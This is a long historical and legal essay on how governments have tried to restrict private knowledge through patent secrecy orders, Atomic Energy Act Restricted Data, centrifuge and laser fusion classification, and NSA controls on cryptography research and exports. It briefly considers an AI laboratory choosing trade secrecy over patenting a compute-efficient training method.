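A secrecy order is a prior restraint, meaning that it forbids speech before it happens, and courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a classified history of the Vietnam War because the government had not justified stopping them. Nestor argues that a private inventor has an even better case than the newspapers did, because the information was never the government's. Courts allow restraints more readily in copyright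 and trade-secret cases, but those cases mostly concern other people's material, while the inventor wants to describe his own work.

The main reply is that the presumption against prior restraint can be overcome. The Supreme Court accepted in 1931 that a government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships, and some inventions are surely as dangerous to disclose. Nestor concedes that the act as a whole may therefore be valid, and thinks the better challenge would come from an inventor whose work posed little danger.

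A secrecy order does more than refuse a patent, because it also bars the inventor from publishing the idea, even if he gives up the patent. A defender of the act could also argue that the inventor asked the government for a legal monopoly and that examining the application for danger is a condition of getting it, but the ban on publishing makes this argument less convincing.

Courts have had little chance to choose between these arguments. Few orders fall on private inventors, and the act's procedure leads to a claim for money rather than a ruling on speech. An agency can also lift the order before a judge reaches the constitutional question, which may leave the inventor with nothing to challenge. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) found no sign of a First Amendment challenge to a John Doe order. Nestor proposes that inventors keep the right to sue after an order ends.

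### The laboratory that never files

Suppose an AI laboratory discovers a way to train a model with half the usual computing. If it applies for a patent, a screener may spot the danger and a defence agency may ask for a secrecy order. Under the order, the laboratory must keep the method from rivals, but it can probably keep using the method in its own data centres, since the order restricts disclosure.

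A secrecy order comes too late if the laboratory has already published the method. In 1979, after secrecy orders on civilian cryptographers had caused a public quarrel, the director of the NSA said there would have been no question of an order if the inventor had chosen an academic journal. Since 2013 American law has made it easier for inventors to publish first. They can disclose an invention anywhere in the world and still apply for an American patent within a year, although they may lose patent rights in countries with stricter rules.

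If the laboratory keeps the method as a trade secret, the Patent Office never sees it. The act does not require anyone to report a discovery, and it gives officials no right to inspect a laboratory. Secrecy carries some risk, because a rival that finds the same method independently is free to use it. That risk may be too great for a drug, which competitors can buy and analyse. A training method is easier to hide, because customers receive only the model's answers.

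When the war agencies met in August 1945 to discuss lifting the orders, some officials feared that a peacetime version would lead inventors to hide their work. Associations of patent owners and lawyers raised a similar concern in 2012, when the Patent Office asked whether it should also keep inventions of great economic value secret. They said companies would do their research elsewhere or stop filing in the United States.

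## What happened when nuclear research was made a government monopoly?

A patent secrecy order applies only to an inventor who seeks a patent. The physicists who worked out how to release nuclear energy mostly wrote papers, and at first no American official tried to stop them, so they had to decide for themselves what to publish.

### Physicists who stopped publishing

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them, a process called fission. If each split released two or more new neutrons, these could split more atoms, and the chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was living in New York, wanted laboratories outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on fission.

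The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed the attempt from letters and interviews. In March 1939 Szilard and his friends persuaded physicists at Columbia University to hold back papers they had already sent to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Under their plan, authors would keep submitting papers to prove who had been first, but journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would see the manuscripts. British physicists and a Washington group working on similar problems promised support.

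Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the proposed pact. Its members feared that others would publish first and that they would then struggle to raise money. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to it, since it seemed to come only from two refugees. In April 1939 the journal *Nature* printed their estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research, and the Columbia group published too.

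A second attempt to withhold research results, in 1940, went much better. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor, and Columbia asked Enrico Fermi, who led its experiments, to keep quiet about a measurement showing that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons. This made carbon suitable for slowing neutrons down inside a reactor. German scientists measured carbon incorrectly later that year and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that a reactor would turn common uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb.

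Szilard had asked a government committee to organise the secrecy, but an admiral at its meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised this through the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences. In June 1940 he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. He told the editors he expected to publish any withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. His committee cleared the harmless papers and circulated the others among a small number of researchers. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, although no law gave it that power.

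The arrangement worked partly because few people had to agree to it. Only a handful of laboratories could do the experiments, and nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office. Authors also kept credit for their discoveries. The fall of France changed minds too. Ernest Lawrence, who ran a major laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

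But voluntary silence depended on authors seeing the danger in their own work. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards plutonium because they had not connected it with fission. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that fission papers had vanished from Western journals and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. By then the Americans no longer relied on goodwill, because the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which began the bomb project, had put the main laboratories under contract.

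### Knowledge that is secret from birth

Contracts and security clearances bound only people who had joined the project. After the war, Congress wanted rules that applied to everyone, and the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the whole field under a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission.

The Commission became the owner of all fissionable material in the country, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Private owners had to surrender their material for compensation. The Commission could lend small amounts for research, but never enough for a weapon, and it had to take the material back from anyone who ignored its safety rules. It also owned every plant that could make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Uranium ore could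 stay in private hands, but once it was mined, nobody could transfer more than unimportant amounts of it without a licence.

Research needed no licence, and the Commission had a duty to encourage it. But the act let the Commission demand reports and inspect private laboratories, which the Invention Secrecy Act has never allowed. The act also abolished patents on inventions that were useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. Anyone who made an invention useful for either purpose had to send the Commission a complete description within 60 days, unless they had described it in a patent application. Inventors therefore could not lawfully keep such inventions from the government as trade secrets.

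The most unusual part of the act was its control of information. It defined Restricted Data as "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to produce power. Such data are secret from the moment they exist, even if no official has reviewed them or knows they exist. They stay restricted unless officials decide that publishing them would be safe. Ordinary classification is narrower. The Federation of American Scientists explains in *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* that the government must normally own or control information before it can classify it.

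A person who disclosed Restricted Data with reason to believe that it would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison. If the person intended to injure the country, the jury could recommend the death penalty. The Commission could also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happened.

The act did not explicitly cover data that a private scientist produced without government help, but officials came to read its phrase "all data" literally. In an article on *Restricted Data* (2021), the historian Alex Wellerstein's book about nuclear secrecy, the Federation of American Scientists called this power to classify private work "constitutionally questionable".

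### What Congress opened in 1954

The monopoly soon lost its main justification. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952. Other countries were planning reactors, and President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 to share peaceful nuclear technology with them. American companies could hardly take part, because the 1946 act did not let the Commission license commercial activities that produced fissionable material, and a uranium reactor produces plutonium as it runs.

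The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private firms not under foreign control own reactors, under licences of up to 40 years. It told the Commission to regulate research reactors as little as it safely could. Only the government could own the fuel until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. Firms could now patent civilian nuclear inventions, but if they had applied for the patent before September 1959, the Commission could make them license it to others for a reasonable royalty. Congress had earlier used compulsory licences against German chemical firms, but the American owners had to be paid.

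Firms also needed to know what the government had learned. By 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission had declassified most of its reactor literature. For the rest, a company could apply for an access permit, which let it use Restricted Data on civilian subjects in its business once its staff had passed background checks. The company could not publish the data. The government still issues these permits under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Permits for Access to Restricted Data*. The opening worked fairly quickly for reactors. The Commission reported three construction permits for power reactors in the first half of 1956.

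Congress kept an emergency power in the new law. If Congress declares a war or a national emergency (a presidential declaration is not enough), officials may suspend any nuclear licence, take back fuel, and enter a private plant and order it to operate, with compensation for any damage.

Information about weapons and the production of fissile material remained Restricted Data. This caused difficulty because the same equipment can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book in Physics Today, describes how companies hoping to profit from centrifuges and laser fusion in the 1960s and afterwards ran into some of the most closely guarded secrets.

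### The gas centrifuge

A gas centrifuge spins a gaseous uranium compound so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall, and the lighter uranium-235 can be drawn off nearer the middle. The Manhattan Project dropped centrifuges because they kept breaking down, and chose gaseous diffusion instead, which pushes the gas through porous barriers in enormous plants. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian captured by the Soviets, helped them build a simpler centrifuge that ran reliably. After his release, the Commission brought him to the University of Virginia, where he reproduced the machine in an unclassified project between 1958 and 1960.

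General Electric estimated that within five years a centrifuge plant could match the price of the Commission's enriched uranium. But Union Carbide, another contractor, reported in February 1960 that a small secret plant would need only about four megawatts of power, while a diffusion plant needed hundreds or thousands. Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (2015), which draws on declassified files, shows that the Commission then decided to classify new centrifuge work, even though its chairman, John McCone, acknowledged that General Electric and Dow Chemical wanted to develop the machine openly.

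American secrecy about centrifuges was useless if the West Germans and Dutch, who had strong programmes, kept publishing. The Germans worried that secret research would look like a weapons programme, which treaties forbade them. Wilhelm Groth, a leading German centrifuge scientist, thought state secrecy would discourage research and investment. Even so, by early 1961 the American, British, West German and Dutch governments had informally agreed to classify new work. News of their negotiations had already leaked to the trade press and then to the front page of the *New York Times*, revealing publicly that centrifuges were important.

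The Commission then restricted American firms' access to its latest centrifuge data. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, reported this to the White House in November 1965, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). By the end of 1966 only about 500 or 600 Americans had ever held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. Companies could not easily hire from so small a group. When the Commission did give firms access to enrichment data, its permits could require them to license what they learned to others at reasonable royalties.

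The secrecy held for roughly fifteen years. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole designs from the Dutch branch of URENCO, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. Pakistan built a plant from them, and his network later supplied Iran and North Korea. The physicist R. Scott Kemp, whose work Wellerstein (2012) recommends in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, studied how the centrifuge went from a nearly abandoned wartime method to a leading proliferation worry. Kemp found that a Union Carbide team of at most fifteen people, starting from the Soviet design, had mastered the centrifuge within fifteen months. This suggests much of the difficulty lay in knowing which design worked.

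### KMS Fusion

In laser fusion, lasers squeeze a pellet of heavy hydrogen until the nuclei join and release energy. The process might someday generate electricity, but the physics of compressing the fuel overlaps with that of a hydrogen bomb, so the Commission treated much of the subject as Restricted Data.

Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, filed patents on laser fusion around the end of the 1960s and joined KMS Fusion, a private company that hoped to sell the energy. The Commission restricted the work, then let the company continue with its own money under the government's security rules. Accounts of the dispute differ. The Energy Department later took over this part of the Commission's work, and Bryan Siebert, a former head of classification there, recalled to the Federation of American Scientists that officials had considered some of the company's technology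 classified. He called Wikipedia's account "inaccurate in many ways."

The company took a legal risk by working under an agreement with the Commission. Under the 1954 act, a nuclear invention made under any contract or "other relationship with the Commission" counted as the Commission's, even if the Commission had paid nothing, unless it waived its claim. A firm whose main assets were its patents could lose them by accepting the agreement it needed to do its work.

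KMS produced fusion neutrons with its laser in 1974. According to the blog post *KMS Fusion* (LastTechAge, 2015), KMS's small team got some of the best results in the field in the 1970s and even the 1980s, but its leaders made bad political mistakes. The company had come to depend on federal money, and it stopped fusion research when it lost that money in 1990.

Secrecy probably was not the main reason KMS failed to sell any energy. Wellerstein told the magazine Inverse that the company had achieved much less than Brueckner promised. Laser fusion is also hard. It took the government's laboratory at Livermore until December 2022 to get more energy out of a pellet than its lasers delivered.

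The case more clearly weakened the secrecy. Brueckner's patents led the government to declassify the earliest Livermore work, because a private inventor was now claiming similar ideas. Other parts stayed secret for another twenty years, until the Energy Department decided in December 1993 to release much of the rest, as Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reported. Japanese and German researchers could then examine the results in detail.

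### SILEX

SILEX, or Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation, is a method of separating uranium-235 that the Australian company Silex Systems began developing in 1992. In 1996, the American enrichment company USEC bought the rights to develop it further.

Public interest groups criticised the classification of private research. In response, the Energy Department adopted a rule in 1998 that only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy could classify such research, in writing, and that the department must announce each decision. On June 26, 2001, the department announced in a few lines of the Federal Register (2001) that the Secretary had classified "certain elements" of the SILEX process, without identifying them. An official described the procedure to Secrecy News (2001), the federation's newsletter, as "non-adversarial" and said that the owners would not contest it. The owners had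 little reason to object, since they needed American approval to build a plant and secrecy kept the details from competitors.

This happens more often than the notice suggests. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then head of the department's classification office, told the federation about at least one other case, which involved a different laser method. He also described a long history of officials approaching private researchers whose work might need review. A researcher may agree to stop discussing the work, and then no notice appears.

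The classification did not prevent commercial development. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a SILEX plant in North Carolina over the objections of arms-control groups, including the Federation of American Scientists. But nobody built it, and Wald still describes the technology as a future possibility in *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel*. Weak demand for enriched uranium after the Fukushima accident of 2011 probably delayed commercial use more than secrecy did.

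### The *Progressive* case

Unlike these companies, a magazine asked a court in 1979 whether Congress can make a private citizen's ideas secret. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. He thought that exposing nuclear secrets would strengthen democratic control of the weapons.

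The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act to stop publication, and federal judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979. The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public or could be worked out from public facts. The government replied that Morland had combined the facts in a way that could help another country build the bomb sooner. Warren was not sure who was right, but he reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would take away some of its freedom for a time, while wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war.

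The magazine appealed. In September 1979, before the appeals court ruled, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn.

So the appeals court never decided whether the First Amendment allows the government to restrain private nuclear speech. Warren's order was a trial judge's temporary ruling, which no other court has to follow. The government could still claim the law worked because it had held up publication for six months, and critics could reply that the secret came out anyway. Officials used the same power on SILEX 22 years later without having to defend it in court.

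### How well the monopoly worked

The physical controls worked best. Bomb material is scarce and hard to make, and in the 1940s and 1950s the plants that made it were so large and used so much electricity that nobody could have run one unnoticed. An inventor with a complete bomb design still had no plutonium. This is probably the main reason no private group is known to have built a nuclear weapon.

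Control of ideas was much weaker. Soviet spies copied some of them, and British, French, German and Dutch scientists worked out others for themselves. Zippe's centrifuge came to America from a Soviet laboratory, so for several years the Americans were hiding a design that their main rival already had. In a closed hearing in 1960, Senator Clinton Anderson asked how secret the method could be if the Russians knew it. McCone conceded that the method might be almost impossible to control but thought that controlling it was "worth trying."

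Civilian research slowed, but it is hard to measure how much. Gross's study of wartime patents has no nuclear equivalent, because nearly the whole field was secret, leaving little to compare it with. Reactor firms seem to have lost little after 1955. The loss in centrifuges looks larger, since URENCO was using them to enrich uranium on an industrial scale while the United States still depended on diffusion. American enrichment is still weak, and in January 2026 the Energy Department announced $2.7 billion in orders to strengthen it, according to the WISE Uranium Project, which follows the industry. Secrecy is only one possible cause of this weakness, since the government already owned working diffusion plants and cheap Russian uranium later undercut American producers.

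Restricted Data also does not expire. Secrecy News (2021), drawing on Wellerstein's book, reported that Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released an unprecedented amount of it in the 1990s, but that the effect did not last. Environmentalists, fusion scientists, arms controllers and historians each wanted different information, and much of the rest interested nobody.

Defenders of the system reply that it only ever had to buy time. Secrecy that cannot stop Germany or Switzerland may still delay a country with fewer engineers, and each year gives diplomats and inspectors a chance to act. Union Carbide estimated the delay for the Commission in 1964. It compared how long countries would need to build a small secret centrifuge plant, capable of making enough uranium for a weapon, with and without knowledge of American work:

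| Type of country | Examples | Years without American knowledge | Years with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced industry | Sweden, Japan, West Germany | 8 | 5 |
| Limited industry | Brazil, India, Israel | About 9 | About 7 |
| Little industry | Egypt, Peru, Pakistan | Could not do it | About 9, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

On these figures, secrecy delayed most countries by two or three years and the poorest by far longer. The figures are rough. In 1960 the same company had estimated that advanced countries would need five years, not eight, and that three-year change is as large as the delay it now attributed to secrecy for most countries.

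Pakistan's case partly supports the defenders. The country was in the weakest group, and it needed stolen designs and a secret network of foreign suppliers to build its plant. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch centrifuge programme, had told the Americans in 1960 that the theory was already public and that only practical know-how was still worth protecting. But the know-how Khan took belonged to a European company, and American law could not protect it. The four governments had only an informal agreement, which failed at a plant in the Netherlands.

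## Did controls on cryptography research hold?

Anyone who understands a new cipher needs only a computer to use it, whereas a stolen bomb design is useless without plutonium. By the 1970s many universities and companies had computers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, therefore could not keep strong ciphers from spreading by guarding a scarce material. It had to slow down the researchers who published them or the companies that sold them.

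### Why public-key cryptography alarmed the NSA

Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages used to need a shared key, a secret setting for the cipher that one of them had to deliver to the other safely. Governments sent keys by courier, but few private users could, so serious cryptography stayed mostly military and diplomatic.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone might be tapping. In an example with small numbers, Alice and Bob openly choose 23 and 5. Alice secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 15, divides 5¹⁵ by 23 and sends back the remainder, 19. Alice then divides 19⁶ by 23, and Bob divides 8¹⁵ by 23. Both get a remainder of 2, which is their key, though neither has sent it. An eavesdropper who saw 23, 5, 8 and 19 would have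 to work out one of the secret numbers. That is easy with numbers this small, but nobody knew a practical way to do it with numbers hundreds of digits long.

In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published RSA, a related system in which anyone can lock a message with a public key but only the owner of the matching private key can unlock it. *Scientific American* described it that August, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

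The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) records two fears at the NSA. Foreign governments might learn that their ciphers were weak and adopt better ones, and the agency would then lose intelligence. Academics might also publish principles similar to those used in American equipment, which would help an enemy attack it. Mitchel Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), a study for the National Academy of Sciences, explains why the second fear was serious. Some American code machines dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030, so one paper could shorten the life of equipment already in use.

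The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had never seen classified work. It still regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal agency history cited by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had found the main ideas a few years earlier. Britain kept them secret until 1997, but this did not stop other people from having the same ideas.

### The letter of 1977

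In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference at Cornell University. He warned that publishing or presenting work on encryption might break the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules on exporting weapons. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own.

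Hellman had earlier asked the agency which subjects he should avoid, and its staff would not tell him. He then asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who thought publication was legal but could not promise that a court would agree. Schwartz told him Stanford would defend him if the government prosecuted, but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. He also advised against letting graduate students speak, since the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. So in October Hellman presented the papers while his students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig stood beside him on the stage, and the government took no action.

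In 1978 the Justice Department's lawyers advised the president's science adviser that the arms regulations were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get approval before disclosing cryptographic ideas. The department did not publicise the advice, and the regulations stayed in force.

### Two secrecy orders in 1978

The NSA next used patent secrecy orders. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had invented a cipher device with the help of a federal grant. On April 21, 1978, he learned that he could discuss it only with federal agents.

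Davida told Congress how poorly the order suited a university. He first heard of it in a phone call, and students waiting to see him overheard his side. A department secretary might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked, but he was supposed to name everyone who had seen it. His chancellor protested, newspapers picked up the story, and in June officials withdrew the order. Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, admitted that the material had already appeared in print. He blamed a middle manager and required a board of senior staff to approve future requests.

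The other order went to Carl Nicolai and his partners, who had invented a device that scrambled voices on telephones and radios. Time magazine reported that the device cost about $100, far less than its competitors, and that the inventors had refused the NSA's offers of research contracts and then consulting work. Inman could not blame a subordinate this time, because he had chosen secrecy himself. His reviewers had disagreed about the threat, and he thought the agency should err on the side of national security. Officials lifted the order that October, and the inventors received their patent in 1980. Inman complained to Congress that the NSA had given the scrambler excellent publicity.

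By 1980 the agency had only seven secrecy orders in force, and six of them covered inventions more than 40 years old. It had largely stopped imposing secrecy orders on new civilian work.

### Pressure through science funding

Most academic cryptographers depended on the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much university research. In June 1975 a researcher who also worked with the NSA told an NSF official that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. The official held back new grants while the foundation's lawyers checked. Six days later they replied that they could find no such law. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the NSF and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over the field. The NSF told them it had already looked into the question. It agreed to send the NSA cryptography proposals for technical comment, but refused to accept secret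 objections.

A Senate committee concluded in 1978 that the NSA had not pressed the National Science Foundation (NSF) to reject grants, but the NSA's own history makes its intentions look less innocent. Rivest had developed RSA with an NSF grant that the NSA had reviewed and approved. In its history, the NSA complains that his proposal was so general that nobody spotted the threat. Corrigan-Gibbs infers that the NSA would otherwise have tried to block the grant.

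In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his next proposal, citing an "interagency matter." Inman then telephoned to say that the NSA wanted to pay for the work. Adleman declined because he feared that the NSA might classify his results and cut off his money if he objected. After protests, the NSF funded him that December under new terms that required him to report any result that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a review before publishing it. MIT thought these terms conflicted with its own policy and negotiated different wording before Rivest accepted his grant in September 1981.

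The foundation kept its independence only because its officials refused several requests. Other funders may have been more cooperative. According to the NSA's history, Inman obtained a promise from the Office of Naval Research to coordinate its grants with the agency. Funders rarely have to explain a rejection, so nobody can say how many projects this coordination stopped.

### The voluntary review of 1981

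In speeches in 1979, Inman proposed a law to control a small core of critical cryptographic information. The government would bear the burden of proof, a special court would review the controls, and anyone who lost money would be compensated. Critics saw this as a second Atomic Energy Act. An internal NSA account called his bill "dead on arrival", since Congress wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions and the Carter administration wanted to loosen military control generally.

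He fell back on negotiation. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included Davida and the NSA's general counsel. None of the academics received a security clearance, so they had to accept without proof that the danger was real. In May 1980 the group voted 7–1 to consider restraints on publication as a working assumption. It rejected a compulsory system, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy the country needed, and in 1981 recommended a voluntary one.

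An author would send a paper to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The agency would promptly return it with any requests for cuts or delay, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even then, the author could still publish. Only Davida dissented. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from its uses, and feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

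Wallerstein reported that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two. The authors and the agency settled both cases. The burden was very light, but these figures are weak evidence that the review protected anything, because an author with a damaging result could decline to submit it. The NSA itself worried that such a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Wallerstein also warned against copying the arrangement elsewhere. Only a few dozen people worked in cryptography, most of them knew one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA was also the world's leading expert on the subject.

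The review lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

### The Fiat-Shamir order of 1987

The NSA's new board did not bind the armed services, which could still request secrecy orders themselves. In 1986 Amos Fiat, Adi Shamir and Uriel Feige, all of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, applied for an American patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing any secret.

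A smart card could hold a secret number *s* while the public knows only the remainder when *s*² is divided by a very large number *n*. In each round the card picks a random number *r* and sends the remainder of *r*² when divided by *n*. The checker tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for *r* or for *r* × *s*, and can test either answer against the public numbers. An impostor can prepare a correct answer to only one of the two questions, so he fails half the time. His chance of passing 20 rounds in a row is less than one in a million. The checker never learns *s*, so he cannot pose as the owner later.

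The three inventors were Israelis who had done the work in Israel. They had already described the method at conferences in several countries, and colleagues around the world had read their work. In January 1987 the Patent Office, at the Army's request, ordered them to keep the method secret and to warn any Americans who had seen it. American cryptographers protested, the NSA apparently took their side, and officials withdrew the order within days.

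### How export law treats knowledge as an item

Export controls began with goods, but a foreign engineer with good enough drawings can make the goods himself. The rules therefore also cover technical data, which the Commerce Department defined in 1979 as any information that someone could use to design, produce or operate an article. In the 1950s the department applied the controls on data so broadly that American scientists had to stamp ordinary letters to foreign colleagues "Export license not required."

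Once export controls treat information as an item, a professor who explains a controlled design to a foreign student in California has made a deemed export. Publishing in an American journal looks like an export to every country at once, because anyone abroad can read it.

Commerce solved the second problem by exempting information that was available to the public. The exemption works well for ordinary science, but it lets a researcher end the control by publishing. To prevent this, officials would have had to inspect papers before publication. A Commerce Department study in 1980 counted about 1.5 million scientific and technical reports a year and 100,000 conference papers. It concluded that even monitoring them after publication would be very expensive and largely useless.

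The State Department controlled encryption under its stricter munitions list, and software made it harder to separate knowledge from goods. Programmers can read source code as text, and a computer can automatically translate it into a working program. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Philip Karn that he could freely export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which included pages of source code. But he needed a licence to export a floppy disk with the same code, because a foreigner would not have to retype it.

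Companies usually had to apply for permission to export each product. In 1992 the government agreed to approve mass-market software quickly if its keys were only 40 bits long. A 40-bit cipher has about a trillion possible keys, and each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit cipher has 65,536 times as many. Netscape made a 128-bit version of its browser for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else.

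### The Zimmermann investigation

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. The free program gave ordinary people strong public-key encryption for their e-mail. Somebody put it on the internet, and it reached other countries within days. Customs officials began to investigate Zimmermann in 1993 for exporting munitions without a licence.

Prosecutors would have had to show that Zimmermann had caused the export, and that making a file available on an American computer counted as exporting it. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a book, which Americans could legally mail to Europe for volunteers to scan into a computer. The government dropped the investigation in January 1996 without charges or explanation. Three years under threat of prison had been hard on Zimmermann, but they hadn't stopped people from using PGP.

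### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration also offered a substitute. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with an 80-bit cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Each chip had its own key, which the government split in half, storing each half at a different federal agency. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves and listen.

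At the start of each call the chip sent a short block of data that identified it to the police. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that only a 16-bit checksum protected this block. A user could try random blocks until the receiving chip accepted one, which took about 65,000 attempts and under an hour on average. The NSA's strong cipher would still encrypt the call, but the police could not use the false block to decrypt it.

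The flaw was embarrassing, but customers had already decided against Clipper. Few people outside the government wanted a telephone whose keys the government held, and foreign buyers had even less reason to want one. Clipper was voluntary, like the 1981 review, but it needed millions of people to cooperate rather than a few dozen professors, and by 1996 the project was effectively over.

### The Bernstein case

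Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence, and it said yes. He sued in 1995.

The government argued that it was regulating what the program did, whatever ideas it might express. Bernstein replied that source code is how computer scientists state ideas precisely to one another. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed with him in 1996, and an appeals court upheld her in 1999 by two votes to one. The majority found that the licensing rules worked as a prior restraint on scientific speech. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline, and did not have to defend a refusal promptly in court. The dissenting judge thought source code was mostly a tool and only incidentally expressive.

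This was the clearest court defeat yet for any of these controls, but it soon lost its legal force. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's opinion, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 another appeals court held, in a case brought by an Ohio law professor, that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the old licensing rules had been valid. The hardest question, whether such controls are constitutional, therefore went unanswered, as it had in the case over the *Progressive* magazine's bomb article.

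### Emergency powers and the relaxations

Congress let the Export Administration Act, the law behind the Commerce Department's controls, lapse in August 1994. The day before it expired, President Clinton declared a national emergency and kept the rules in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The threat he named was essentially unrestricted foreign access to American goods and technology if the rules ended.

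This did not affect encryption at first, because the State Department's munitions list rested on a permanent statute. In November 1996 Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. The change was meant to help industry, but it also made the control of programs like Bernstein's depend on emergency powers, although nobody claimed that an encryption crisis had begun. Opponents of the rules could also cite the emergency act's exemption for informational materials, but the courts that ruled for Bernstein relied on the First Amendment.

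The 1996 relaxation let companies export 56-bit products for only two years, and only if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover users' keys. Few customers wanted such systems. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to remove most of the controls, and the administration relented. From January 2000 companies could sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a single technical review, and programmers could post open source code after notifying the government. Some sales to foreign governments still required a license, and exports to embargoed countries remained banned.

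### What failed and what partly worked

The attempts to stop publication failed almost completely. No American cryptographer is known to have permanently withheld an important result because of the 1977 letter or an order, and the two withdrawn orders of 1978 drew more attention to the inventions. The government could act against people only after they had written or said something, and by then copies were usually in circulation. It also had to defend each step in public, and Hellman noticed that newspapers naturally sided with the professors.

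The export rules worked better on companies. A large firm can't ignore a licence requirement, since it wants to sell abroad and has a great deal to lose. It also prefers to make one product for every market, so the rules weakened software sold in the United States too. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study requested by Congress, found that the rules had reduced the availability of strong encryption inside the country. To comply, IBM gave the NSA 24 bits of each 64-bit key in the export edition of Lotus Notes, so the agency had to guess only the remaining 40.

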